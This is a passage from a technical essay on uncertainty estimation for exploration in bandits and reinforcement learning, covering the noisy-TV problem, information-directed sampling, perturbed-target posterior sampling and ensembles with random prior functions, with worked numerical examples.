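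The opposite error is to base the bonus on the noise alone. Many surrogates approximate a computer simulation that returns the same output every time it is run on the same input. The noise is then zero, so a bonus based on a correct estimate of it is also zero, and UCB becomes greedy. Suppose one trial of A has returned 0.5. A scores 0.5 and B scores 0, its prior mean, so the agent never tries B, although B has a 31% chance of being better. An epistemic bonus would raise B's score to 2, so the agent would try B, and a single trial would show which option is better.

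### The noisy TV

Some reinforcement learning agents receive a "curiosity" bonus for reaching situations that their model predicts badly. The bonus is usually the squared prediction error, whose expected value is the squared error of the model's average prediction plus the variance of the noise. Learning removes the first part but not the second, so an agent can collect the bonus indefinitely from anything random, the standard example being a television showing static.

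Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested this television in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. Their agent started in one room of a nine-room virtual maze and was rewarded only for reaching the room furthest away. It never found the goal without curiosity, but typically learned to reach it every time with curiosity. When they added the television and an action that switched it to a random channel, learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal after much longer training.

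One version of Burda and colleagues' agent predicted only features that helped identify its own actions, which should filter out some kinds of irrelevant noise. This didn't solve the problem, because the agent controlled the channel. The researchers designed the maze to produce this effect, which they had not seen in the video games they tested.

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, measured the harm from this mistake on a 30 × 30 grid. Each cell showed a picture of 200 black or white pixels, which stayed the same in one half of the grid and was replaced by a new random picture on every visit in the other half. The agent took 35,000 steps while a model learned to predict the pictures. The score was the model's error on the half with fixed pictures, averaged over five runs.

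An agent rewarded for prediction error finished with an error of 7.11 on the learnable half of the environment, against 2.35 for an agent that moved at random. Predicting 0.5 for every pixel gives an error of 7.07, so the first agent's model had learned essentially nothing about that half. The agent had stopped visiting it within the first few thousand steps.

To remove the noise from the agent's reward, Bhaskara and Wang train a second network to estimate how much error remains in each cell after the model has trained on it. The reward is the current error minus this estimate. The final error fell to 1.86, close to the 1.74 they achieved by supplying the true noise level. The second network's estimate came within 5% of the true noise level in the random cells by step 400, because learning how hard a picture is to predict is easier than learning the picture. Random walking already works well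 in this simple grid, so the experiment is stronger evidence of the failure than of the remedy's value.

*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) subtracts a noise variance, predicted by a second output of the model, from the prediction error. In small worlds of connected rooms, the agent explored about as well as an ordinary curious agent when there was no noisy television, and much better when there was one. The method's weakness is that the second output learns the average squared error, whatever its cause. Early in training, much of that error comes from ignorance, so subtracting it removes the signal the agent needs.

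A comparison by Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, is consistent with this concern. They used a simulated car in a valley, divided its possible positions and speeds into 100 regions, and counted how many regions each agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra action that froze the car and showed random numbers. The table gives the average coverage over five runs:

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
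|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Prediction error minus predicted noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Disagreement within an ensemble | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |

Hou and colleagues' own method, learning progress, rewards the agent when the model's error falls below the error expected before its latest update, which doesn't happen for pure noise. The method lost the least coverage when noise was added, but its lead over the ensemble in the noisy version was smaller than the variation between runs. Without noise, it explored less than the ensemble.

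Ensemble disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty, yet the agent using it still covered a third less. Some of that loss may be reasonable, since noise makes each trial less informative. Even a perfect epistemic bonus would attract the agent to the television for a while, but the attraction would fade, unlike with prediction error.

### Noise in the value of an action

In reinforcement learning, the return of an action is the total reward that follows it, usually with later rewards counting for less. Distributional reinforcement learning predicts the whole distribution of returns, and the width of that distribution is easily mistaken for a good exploration bonus.

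*Information-Directed Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikolov, Kirschner and colleagues, 2018) describes how several distributional agents explored. The best-known ones took occasional random actions and did not use the width of the return distribution. Others acted optimistically on that distribution in environments without randomness. One agent drew a set of network parameters, then drew a return for each action and took the action with the highest draw. This is the mistaken form of Thompson sampling described above, and Nikolov and colleagues point out that it favours noisier actions and can slow learning.

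The distribution's width can still carry some information about ignorance. Nikolov and colleagues show that training targets vary even in a deterministic environment, because the agent computes them from its own changing behaviour. A wide distribution early in training may therefore partly reflect unsettled estimates. This may help explain why optimism about returns can work in deterministic environments, but it gives no reason to expect optimism to work when the rewards themselves are random.

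Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two uncertainties. Their networks predict quantiles of the return, such as the values that it exceeds 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. The spread of one network's quantiles seems to measure noise, but with little data each quantile is itself a poor estimate, and these errors add to the spread. So they train two networks, each an approximate draw from the posterior, with outputs $y_i^A$ and $y_i^B$ for quantile $i$, and compute

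$$\tilde\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[(y_i^A - y_i^B)^2\big], \qquad \tilde\sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}} = \mathrm{Cov}_i\big(y_i^A,\, y_i^B\big).$$

Suppose one network predicts quantiles of −1, 0 and 1 and the other predicts 1, 2 and 3. They differ by 2 at every quantile, so the epistemic variance is ½ × 2² = 2. Both sets of quantiles have the same spread around their own mean, and the covariance between them gives an aleatoric variance of 2/3. The networks' independent errors cancel out of the covariance on average, so both estimates are unbiased if the networks are independent draws from the posterior.

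In a small grid world, an agent could reach its goal by a safe path worth 4 points or along a cliff edge worth 4.8 on average, where wind had a 5% chance of blowing it off. The agent used its estimate of epistemic uncertainty to explore by Thompson sampling and its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty to penalize risk. Over 30 runs, it fell less often than a second agent that used the spread of a single network's quantiles as its noise estimate. The second agent overestimated the noise and took longer to identify the safe path.

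On five simplified Atari games, a version without the risk penalty scored significantly higher than a distributional agent that explored with random actions. The two agents differed only in how they chose actions, so the result supports exploring with an epistemic estimate. It doesn't show how much separating epistemic uncertainty from noise contributed, because Clements and colleagues did not test an agent that explored with total uncertainty on these games.

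### Noise estimates in design optimisation

Ansari, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2023), in *Large-Batch, Iteration-Efficient Neural Bayesian Design Optimization*, compared surrogates with and without aleatoric uncertainty. Their method searches for designs that do well on several objectives at once, such as an aircraft wing's lift and lift-to-drag ratio. An ensemble of ten networks predicts each objective. In each round, the method tests a large batch of the designs that offer the best trade-offs between high predictions and high disagreement among the networks.

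They ran it on three standard mathematical test problems with batches of 1,000 designs. They then replaced their ensemble with the original type, in which each network also predicts the noise variance, and included that variance in the uncertainty. This gave no benefit on one problem and slowed convergence on the other two. The test problems have no noise, so a correct noise estimate would have been zero and made no difference. The harm must have come from wrong estimates or from worse predictions, since a network that also has to predict a variance is harder to train. The experiment introduced both possible causes at once, so we can't tell which mattered more.

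Ansari and colleagues also found noise estimates useful, but they subtracted them instead of adding them. They built a curve with two equally high peaks, one in a region without data and the other in a region with heavy noise. When the program ignored the noise, more than 93% of its 1,000 choices were in the noisy region. When they subtracted a large multiple of the estimated noise from both the prediction and the epistemic uncertainty, every choice was at the unexplored peak.

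They repeated this on a simulated colour printer with added noise. Eight rounds of 1,000 designs yielded 46 noise-free designs without the penalty and 4,982 with a strong one. To get reliable noise estimates for this test, they had to hold six of the printer's eight ink channels constant. They warn that on the full problem the networks often predict noise where there is none or miss noise that is there.

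### How much one trial teaches

Penalizing noise is right when the user wants reliable designs. Noise also matters to an agent that cares only about average reward, because it limits how much the agent learns from each trial. If the epistemic variance of an option is $\sigma^2$ and its noise variance is $\rho^2$, one trial reduces the epistemic variance to $\sigma^2\rho^2/(\sigma^2+\rho^2)$.

UCB and Thompson sampling account for past noise through the posterior, but they ignore how noisy the next trial will be. Kirschner and Krause (2018) show the consequence in *Information Directed Sampling and Bandits with Heteroscedastic Noise* by taking any bandit problem and giving every action a twin with the same value but much noisier outcomes. The quieter twin gives the same expected reward and more information, but neither rule prefers it, because both rank actions only by their possible values,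 which are the same for the twins.

Information-directed sampling, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy proposed in 2014, weighs the possible loss from an action against what the agent would learn from it. In its simplest form, Kirschner and Krause's version chooses

$$x_t = \arg\min_x \frac{\hat\Delta_t(x)^2}{I_t(x)}, \qquad I_t(x) = \log\left(1 + \frac{\sigma_t(x)^2}{\rho(x)^2}\right).$$

Here $\hat\Delta_t(x)$ is a pessimistic estimate of the regret, equal to the highest value any option could plausibly have minus the lowest value $x$ could plausibly have. $I_t(x)$ measures the information gained from one trial of $x$, and is small when the agent already knows the value of $x$ well or when the outcome is very noisy.

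For the two options at the start of this section, take two standard deviations as the plausible range. A's value lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and B's between −2 and 2. The regret estimate is 2 + 0.2 = 2.2 for A and 2 + 2 = 4 for B, so B looks riskier. But the information is about 0.0001 for A and 4.6 for B. The ratio of squared regret to information is about 49,000 for A and 3.5 for B, so the agent tries B. Between twins the regret estimates are equal, so the rule always picks the less noisy one.

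Kirschner and Krause tested their methods on random problems with 30 actions, whose noise levels ranged from 0.1 to 1. Over 500 trials, the versions that sought information about a promising action had lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling, even when those rules gave less weight to noisy observations. The advantage disappeared when all actions had equal noise. A version that sought information about every action explored too much. Their analysis assumes that the agent knows each action's noise level in advance.

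Nikolov and colleagues adapted the rule to deep reinforcement learning, where the agent has to estimate both quantities. They estimate $\sigma^2$ from the disagreement within an ensemble and $\rho^2$ from a learned return distribution. A wide return distribution counts against an action, because a single try would reveal little about the action's average return. They report a significant improvement over other exploration methods on Atari games.

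The agent can also use noise to decide how much weight to give each past trial. *Variance-Aware Linear UCB with Deep Representation for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Bui, Mallada and Liu, 2025) fits a linear model to the features in a network's last hidden layer and weights each observation by the inverse of its noise variance. In Bayesian linear regression, this amounts to giving each trial its own $\sigma^2$ in the formula for $\Sigma$.

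Let $R$ be the largest possible noise, $d$ the number of features and $\sigma_t^2$ a known upper bound on the noise variance in round $t$. If the network is wide enough, the regret after $T$ rounds is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

$$R\sqrt{dT} + d\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{t=1}^T \sigma_t^2},$$

compared with $Rd\sqrt{T}$ for the same method without weights. When most rounds have little noise, the bound improves by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. When every round is as noisy as possible, there is no real improvement.

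In practice the agent doesn't know $\sigma_t^2$. For rewards between $a$ and $b$ with mean $h$, the variance can be at most $(b-h)(h-a)$, so Bui and colleagues estimate this bound by using the network's predicted mean for $h$. In a simulation with four actions and 10,000 rounds, they drew a new noise variance between 0 and 1 in each round. The weighted method finished with a regret below 1,000, about 600 less than the unweighted one. Because the noise didn't depend on the action, the agent couldn't choose less noisy actions, so the gain must have come from better use of the data.

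The weighted method also had lower regret on four real datasets, including two sets of images, but those results are harder to interpret. The agent earned 1 for naming the correct class and 0 otherwise. An image has one fixed label, so the reward has no noise. The estimated variance $h(1-h)$ is still large whenever the network predicts a value near 0.5, so the method treats the network's ignorance as noise. The lower regret may come from some other effect of the weights.

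In the simulation, Bui and colleagues also compared ways of obtaining the variance. The true variance gave the lowest regret, followed by an estimate based on the range of rewards. Estimating the variance directly with the network gave higher regret than this cruder estimate.

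## When do perturbed targets give correct uncertainty after all?

Target noise that changes at every training step averages out. Noise that stays fixed while a model trains does not, because the model ends up fitting the noisy targets instead of the original ones. In linear regression with Gaussian noise, this can produce exactly the right uncertainty. Osband and colleagues prove this for the following procedure:

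1. Add to each outcome $y_i$ a random number $z_i$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the same variance as the noise already in the outcomes.
2. Draw a random set of weights $\tilde\theta$, called the anchor, from the prior.
3. Find the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \big(y_i + z_i - \theta^\top x_i\big)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\,\|\theta - \tilde\theta\|^2 .$$

The resulting weights are one exact draw from the posterior. Repeating the procedure with new noise and a new anchor gives another, independent draw.

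To prove it, set the derivative to zero. With $\Sigma$ as the posterior covariance from Bayesian linear regression, the solution is

$$\hat\theta = \Sigma\left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top (y + z) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\tilde\theta\right).$$

This is a linear function of Gaussian random numbers, so it is Gaussian too, and only its mean and covariance remain to be checked. The noise $z$ has mean zero and the anchor has mean $\bar\theta$, so the mean of $\hat\theta$ is the posterior mean $m$. The noise has covariance $\sigma^2 I$ and the anchor has covariance $\lambda I$, which gives

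$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\theta) = \Sigma\left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top X + \frac{1}{\lambda} I\right)\Sigma = \Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\Sigma = \Sigma .$$

The first term in the bracket comes from the target noise and the second from the anchor. The noise simulates the variation the agent would see if it repeated all its trials, and the anchor simulates the variation among functions that seemed plausible before any trial.

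### What the noise and the anchor each contribute

Take options A and B again, with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1. The fitted value of an option with $n$ trials is the sum of its perturbed outcomes plus the anchor, divided by $n+1$. Its variance has two parts:

| Trials | From the noise, $n/(n+1)^2$ | From the anchor, $1/(n+1)^2$ | Total, equal to the exact variance |
|---|---|---|---|
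| 0 (option B) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 9 (option A) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

Each trial has its own independent noise term, and the average of many such terms is small, so the spread shrinks at the right rate without anyone counting the trials. The jitter from fresh noise had the right size only if the programmer set the step size from the number of trials.

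Nearly all of A's uncertainty comes from the noise, and all of B's comes from the anchor. Without the anchor, the variances would be 0.09 for A and 0 for B, which reverses the true order. Thompson sampling would then choose B about one time in fifteen instead of one time in three. If the agent had tried A 99 times with the same average outcome, the chance of choosing B without the anchor would be about three in ten million, compared with 31% under the exact posterior. So even frozen target noise represents uncertainty only about options the agent has tried.

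The noise is still needed to get A's variance right. With the anchor alone, the variances are 0.01 for A and 1 for B. The order is right, but A's variance is ten times too small. *Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues, 2020) shows more generally that, when both prior and likelihood are Gaussian, an anchor drawn from the prior gives the exact variance for parameters that the data do not affect, and usually too small a variance for the others.

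They also prove that an anchor with a larger variance can give the exact posterior without any target noise. In the example, A's anchor would need a variance of 10 and B's a variance of 1. But to choose these variances, the programmer must first know how tightly the data constrain each parameter, which is infeasible to calculate in all but the simplest models. Adding noise to the targets avoids that calculation.

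The noise must also match the randomness of the outcomes. For a computer simulation without randomness, the correct target noise is zero, and all the uncertainty comes from the anchor. One run of A then determines its value exactly. If the programmer adds noise of variance 1 anyway and fits the noisy result exactly, A's variance will still be 1 after the run, the same as B's. The agent then can't distinguish an option whose value has been measured exactly from one that has never been tried.

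### Perturbed histories

The idea of exploring by fitting randomised data comes from reinforcement learning. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) proposed randomised least-squares value iteration, in which an agent estimates the long-run value of its actions by linear regression and adds randomness to the estimates to explore. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) describes training on randomly perturbed data as a computationally practical way to explore when rewards are delayed. Like the procedure above, *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2019) uses perturbed rewards and a random draw from the prior. It states that the noise should be large enough to dominate the error in the agent's estimates.

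In bandits, Kveton, Szepesvári and colleagues (2019), in *Perturbed-History Exploration in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, developed a version that needs no prior and no knowledge of the noise level. It applies to rewards between 0 and 1. In every round, the agent gives each option a set of invented rewards, decided by fair coin flips, in proportion to its number of real ones. An option with $s$ trials and a total reward of $V$ gets $as$ flips, of which $U$ come up heads, and its score is

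$$\frac{V + U}{(a+1)\,s}.$$

The agent picks the option with the highest score, then replaces the flips with new ones for the next round. The flips pull every option's average towards ½ by the same proportion, so on average they do not change the ranking. A fair coin flip has the largest variance possible for a random number between 0 and 1, so with $a > 1$ the added noise is greater than the noise in the real rewards, whatever their distribution.

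This much noise is needed because the best option can have an unlucky start. Suppose it fails on its first two trials, and a rival succeeds 60% of the time. With $a = 0.5$, the best option gets one coin flip, so its score is at most 1/3. The rival's score settles at about 0.57, so the agent never tries the best option again. With $a = 2$, the best option gets four flips and scores 0.67 if they all come up heads, while the rival's score settles at about 0.53. The agent therefore returns to the best option after about sixteen rounds on average.

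Kveton and colleagues prove that for any $a > 2$ the regret over $n$ rounds with $K$ options is at most of order $\sqrt{Kn\log n}$, so the average regret per round falls to zero as $n$ grows. They tested three values of $a$ on random problems with ten options and 10,000 rounds. With $a = 0.5$, regret grew linearly on problems where each trial either succeeded or failed. With $a = 1.1$, which their proof does not cover, the method did about as well as Thompson sampling and better than the four other methods, two of which were versions of UCB.

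*Perturbed-History Exploration in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2019) extends the method to options with features by fitting a linear model to the real and invented rewards together. Neither method has a random anchor. An option with no trials gets no invented rewards, so Kveton and colleagues have the agent try every option once before it compares scores.

### Neural bandits with perturbed rewards

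*Learning Neural Contextual Bandits Through Perturbed Rewards* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to neural networks. After each round, its algorithm, NPR, draws new Gaussian noise for every reward received so far, trains the network on the noisy rewards, and chooses the option with the highest predicted reward. The noise stays fixed during each round of training, so these are frozen perturbations.

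NPR also begins by trying every option once. It sets the initial weights so that two halves of the network cancel and the output starts at exactly zero. During training, a penalty keeps the weights close to these initial values. The penalty thus acts as an anchor that is the same in every round.

The variance formula in their proof shows what follows. A very wide network behaves approximately like linear regression on its gradient features, the derivatives of its output with respect to the weights. Let $g$ be these features for some option, suitably scaled, let $g_i$ be those of the option tried in round $i$, and let $\kappa$ be the strength of the penalty. With $M = \sum_i g_i g_i^\top + \kappa I$, target noise of variance $s^2$ gives the prediction a variance of

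$$s^2\left(g^\top M^{-1} g - \kappa\, g^\top M^{-2} g\right).$$

For an option unrelated to anything the agent has tried, $M^{-1}g = g/\kappa$. Both terms equal $\|g\|^2/\kappa$ and cancel, so the variance is zero. With $s^2 = \kappa = 1$, the formula gives $0.1 - 0.01 = 0.09$ for A and $1 - 1 = 0$ for B, which are the noise contributions in the table above. The network would predict exactly 0 for B in every round. Since the expected rewards in this setting lie between 0 and 1, the agent would almost always choose an option that had earned any reward over B.

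After one trial each of A and B, the variance of each prediction is no longer zero, but the noise supplies only 0.25, half the exact value of 0.5. Jia and colleagues compensate with larger noise. Their rule doubles the noise variance in this case, which raises the variance of each prediction to the exact 0.5. After nine trials, the same doubling gives 0.18, while the exact value is 0.1. Another factor, which grows slowly as data accumulate, increases the noise further.

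NPR therefore does not sample from a posterior, and its regret guarantee holds without that. The proof relies on the predictions settling near the true values as data accumulate, and on each option having, in every round, at least about a 5% chance of a prediction no lower than its true value, apart from a small approximation error. Regret after $T$ rounds is then of order $\tilde d\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, where the effective dimension $\tilde d$ is roughly the number of independent directions in which the options' gradient features vary.

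The theorem covers a fixed set of options and extremely wide networks. For a three-layer network, 10,000 rounds and a penalty of strength 1, the required width is more than $10^{63}$ units per layer, up to an unspecified constant. The three-layer networks in most of the experiments had 64 units per layer. Trying every option once is also impossible in a problem like the enzyme search, with 3.2 million variants and only a few hundred measurements.

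In simulations with two nonlinear reward functions, NPR still had about the same regret as NeuralUCB and NeuralTS, two established methods that compute uncertainty directly from the gradient features. The agent chose among 20 options per round, drawn from a pool of 100, for 10,000 rounds. NeuralUCB and NeuralTS took much longer to choose an option because they had to invert a 7,460 × 7,460 matrix. When they used only the diagonal of the matrix to save time, their regret rose significantly. On six classification datasets, NPR matched or beat the best of the other neural methods.

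I read this as evidence that the method explores efficiently, and as weak evidence about its uncertainty. The rewards in the classification tasks had little or no noise, as in the image tasks of Bui and colleagues, so the correct target noise would have been close to zero. Jia and colleagues instead chose the noise level by trying values between 0.0001 and 1 in the first 1,000 rounds. They also did not test the same network without perturbation, so we can't tell how much the noise contributed. NPR also trains on the whole history after every round, which they call "prohibitively expensive".

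### Keeping the noise from one round to the next

NPR draws new noise for the entire history in every round, which adds up to about 50 million random numbers over 10,000 rounds. *Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (Sun, Wang and Xu, 2025) avoids this by training several networks in parallel. Each network keeps its old noise and needs only one new random number per round. To choose an option, the agent picks one network at random and follows its predictions.

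They prove a regret bound of order $\tilde d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$, worse than NPR's by a factor of $\sqrt{\tilde d}$. They attribute the extra factor to the reuse of old noise, which makes the perturbations harder to control in the proof, and leave open whether a better proof could remove this factor. All the networks start from the same weights, so this method has no random anchor either. It too begins by trying every option once. Their algorithm for generalised linear models, where the reward is a known function of a linear score, does include a random anchor.

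The theorem requires target noise greater than the noise in the outcomes, but the experiments used less. In the simulations, the outcomes had a standard deviation of 0.5 and the target noise 0.1, a 25-fold difference in variance. Ten networks with this setting still had regret similar to that of NeuralUCB, NeuralTS and an NPR-style method. With 50 options and one initial trial of each, these problems apparently needed little further exploration. Kveton and colleagues' results with $a = 0.5$ show that too little noise can be disastrous on other problems.

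### When some outcomes are noisier than others

So far the noise has had the same variance for every option. Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, extend the linear theory to noise whose variance $\sigma^2(x)$ depends on the option. Their first proposition says that a fitted model is still an exact posterior draw if it minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\big(y_i + z_i - \theta^\top x_i\big)^2}{\sigma^2(x_i)} + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\|\theta - \tilde\theta\|^2,$$

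where each $z_i$ has variance $\sigma^2(x_i)$. Noisier outcomes get more target noise and less weight.

In the earlier example with 10,000 very noisy trials of A and one precise trial of B, this procedure gives both options the correct variance of 1/101. If the programmer used A's noise level for both, B's variance would be 0.99, about 100 times too large.

The second proposition covers models trained with neither noise nor an anchor. In linear regression, they all reach the same solution, so they have no spread at all. (Neural networks can differ through their random starting weights.)

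Their main theorem describes how well an anchor can do without target noise if the programmer may choose the anchor's variance freely. The covariance of the fitted models is then proportional to $\Sigma^2$ instead of $\Sigma$, which squares the ratios between variances. B's exact variance is ten times A's, but with an anchor alone it is a hundred times A's. No single anchor variance is right for both, since increasing it tenfold corrects A but makes B's variance ten times too large.

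The theorem turns this into a lower bound on the error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the exact posterior and the distribution of the fitted models:

$$\frac12 \sum_{i=1}^d \ln\frac{1 + T\bar\gamma}{1 + T\gamma_i}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of trials, $\gamma_i$ is the average signal-to-noise ratio in direction $i$, and $\bar\gamma$ is the mean of these ratios. The signal is the prior variance of the part of the reward that depends on that direction. The bound is zero when all the ratios are equal and grows as they become more unequal. They can differ because some outcomes are noisier, or because the data cover some directions more than others. The theorem assumes that inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution. A bandit agent instead concentrates its trials on promising options, which is likely to make the coverage more uneven.

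If the noise is constant and the inputs cover all directions evenly, an anchor with a larger variance is enough without target noise, although the right variance depends on the number of data points. Target noise is also unnecessary when the outcomes have almost no noise.

Experiments with neural networks fit this theory fairly well. Gaussian noise makes little sense for class labels, so Dwaracherla and colleagues perturbed the data by giving each example a random weight, drawn once per network and then held fixed. In the basic version, each example has a 50% chance of being left out and otherwise counts double. They scored the networks on joint predictions for several inputs, which can show whether a model distinguishes ignorance from noise. All the networks in the comparisons below also had a random prior.

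On small artificial problems, random weights did not improve results significantly when the team tuned the prior separately for each problem. They did help when the team used one setting for all problems, and when it made one class noisier by changing a quarter of its training labels.

On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, random weights did not help when the labels were left unchanged. After a quarter of the labels in five of the classes were changed, leaving out 10% or 25% of the examples at random clearly improved joint predictions. That comparison used only five random seeds and ten networks per ensemble.

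They also tested Thompson sampling on a small linear bandit with four actions, each with a different noise variance. Models with both an anchor and target noise had the lowest regret, models with only an anchor had more, and models with neither had far more. The researchers gave the first group the true noise variances, so it used the exact posterior. The result therefore shows that correct uncertainty helps, but the experiment didn't test how well the method works with estimated variances.

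### The conditions for success

The exact result requires a model that is linear in its weights and outcomes with Gaussian noise. Osband and colleagues call it a "sanity check" for methods that they then apply to neural networks, where the fitted models are no longer exact posterior draws. Within the linear case, the procedure must meet five more conditions. The table shows what happens to A, with nine trials, and B, with none, when the programmer breaks one condition at a time:

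| Condition | How it is broken | Variance of A (exact: 0.1) | Variance of B (exact: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The noise stays fixed during training | New noise at every step | about 0.01 | 1 |
| The noise has the same variance as the outcomes | Variance of 4 instead of 1 | 0.37 | 1 |
| Each data point has its own noise | The same random number added to all nine outcomes | 0.82 | 1 |
| Each model has its own random anchor | The same anchor for every model | 0.09 | 0 |
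| Training continues until the fit is complete | 50 steps of size 0.01, starting from zero | 0.10 | 0.16 |

The last row matters most for neural networks, because people often stop training them early. A's weight converges quickly because nine outcomes and the anchor all pull on it. Only the anchor pulls on B's weight, so after 50 steps that weight has moved about 40% of the way to the anchor. Early stopping therefore removes uncertainty mainly where the agent has no data. One remedy is to add the anchor to the model's output as a fixed random function, so that the models disagree about B even before training.

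## How does an ensemble express ignorance, and why does it need a prior?

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task. Each model makes its own prediction for every option, and the spread of these predictions is used to measure epistemic uncertainty. Ideally, the data make the predictions similar for options the agent has tried often but let them differ for the rest. How much they differ there depends on what made the models different in the first place.

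*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed a method that is still the usual starting point. Several networks, with five the recommended default, start from different random weights, and each trains on the whole dataset, shuffled in a different order. Giving each network its own random resample of the data made the results worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct data points, and neural networks usually do better with more data.

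For regression, each network also has a second output that predicts the noise variance. If member $m$ of $M$ predicts a mean $\mu_m$ and a noise variance $\sigma_m^2$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means, the variance of the combined prediction is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^M \sigma_m^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^M (\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2 .$$

This is the law of total variance, with the members standing in for the posterior. The first term is the noise, and the second is the disagreement between members, which Thompson sampling and UCB need. Suppose five members predict 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 for option A, and −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 for option B, all with a noise variance of 1. The noise term is then 1 for both options, while the disagreement is 0.004 for A and 0.5 for B.

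Lakshminarayanan and colleagues argue against using disagreement alone. On 20 noisy points from the curve $x^3$, error bands based only on disagreement were worse than those from an ensemble that also learned the noise. But the researchers wanted the bands to cover new outcomes, which include noise, so the result doesn't count against using disagreement to guide exploration.

Five members give only a rough estimate of the posterior variance. Even if each were an exact draw from the posterior, the estimate would typically be off by about 70%, compared with about 14% for 100 members. A small ensemble can also miss an option. If A has nine trials and B has none, a draw from the exact posterior gives B the higher value one time in three, so there is a 13% chance that none of five members does, and a chance of under 2% with ten members. If no member gives B the higher value, an agent that picks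 a member at random and takes its highest-valued option will keep choosing A, and trials of A will not change any member's value for B.

### Where the disagreement comes from

As Dwaracherla and colleagues proved, linear models trained with neither noise nor random anchors are identical if the loss includes a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, the starting weights still matter for B. Training never touches B's weight, so each member keeps its random starting value. The table gives the variance among the members for A, with nine trials, and B, with none, if the starting weights and the prior both have variance 1:

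| How the members differ | Penalty | A (exact: 0.1) | B (exact: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | none | 0 | 1 |
| Random starting weights | towards zero | 0 | 0 |
| Random anchors | towards each anchor | 0.01 | 1 |
| Random anchors and frozen perturbations | towards each anchor | 0.1 | 1 |

Random starting weights can therefore act as an accidental prior. Programmers choose the size of these weights to make training stable, so the size matches a sensible belief about B only by luck. The penalty, which people add to improve predictions, removes this prior completely if training runs long enough.

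A neural network's loss has many low points, so the members of an ensemble usually end up different even with a penalty. But nothing ensures that they differ enough. Suppose an agent has tried many actions and every reward was zero. All members may then learn to predict zero everywhere, as Osband and colleagues point out in their paper on prior functions. This can happen because a network's predictions share weights, so shrinking the last layer's weights, for example, pushes the predictions towards zero for tried and untried actions alike. Resampling the data doesn't help, because every resample is also all zeros. The agent would have no reason to try anything new, even though it hasn't tried most of the available actions.

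### A fixed random function for each member

Osband and colleagues' remedy gives each member a prior function, which training never changes. Their algorithm builds member $k$ as follows:

1. Start a trainable network $f_k$ from random weights.
2. Make a perturbed copy of the data, by adding frozen noise to the outcomes or by resampling.
3. Draw a random function $p_k$, usually another network with random weights, and keep it fixed.
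4. Train $f_k$ so that the sum $f_k(x) + p_k(x)$ fits the perturbed data.

Each member predicts the sum of a learned function $f_k$ and a prior function $p_k$. Where there are data, $f_k$ learns to correct the errors in $p_k$, so the members agree. Elsewhere, there are no data to train this correction, so the differences among the prior functions remain in the predictions.

In the example with zero rewards, $f_k$ has to learn $-p_k$ at the actions the agent has tried. All members would predict zero everywhere only if each $f_k$ also matched $-p_k$ where it has no data, which is very unlikely. The members therefore disagree about untried actions, and this encourages exploration because the agent looks for the highest prediction. If a member's values for two untried actions are independent draws with mean 0 and variance 1, the higher of the two is 0.56 on average, which is above the zero predicted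 for the actions already tried.

In a linear model, this method is the same as pulling the weights towards a random anchor. If $\tilde\theta$ are the anchor's weights and $\theta$ the trainable ones, the prediction is $(\tilde\theta + \theta)^\top x$, and a penalty on $\|\theta\|^2$ penalizes the distance between the total weights and the anchor. The two versions differ when training stops early. If the trainable part starts at zero, the prior function gives B a variance of 1 from the beginning, whereas the anchored version reached only 0.16 after 50 steps.

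Osband and colleagues found that the prior function worked significantly better than the anchor for deep networks in reinforcement learning. They suggest two reasons. A network may have millions of weights but only a few outputs, so it makes sense to state prior beliefs about the outputs. Very different weights can also produce the same function, so the weights' distance from an anchor is a poor measure of how much a prediction has changed.

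The other reason is that starting weights strongly affect how well a network trains and generalises. If they also serve as the prior, a programmer who wants more initial disagreement must use larger starting weights, which may harm training. With a separate prior function, the programmer can multiply $p_k$ by any scale without changing the starting weights of $f_k$.

### How much the prior helps trained networks

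Dwaracherla and colleagues compared ensembles with and without prior functions on classification problems. They scored both single predictions and joint predictions, in which the model gives a probability for a whole list of labels. To build each list, they picked two inputs at random and drew from them ten times with replacement, so the same input appeared more than once, as in the earlier example of two people's answers to the same drawing.

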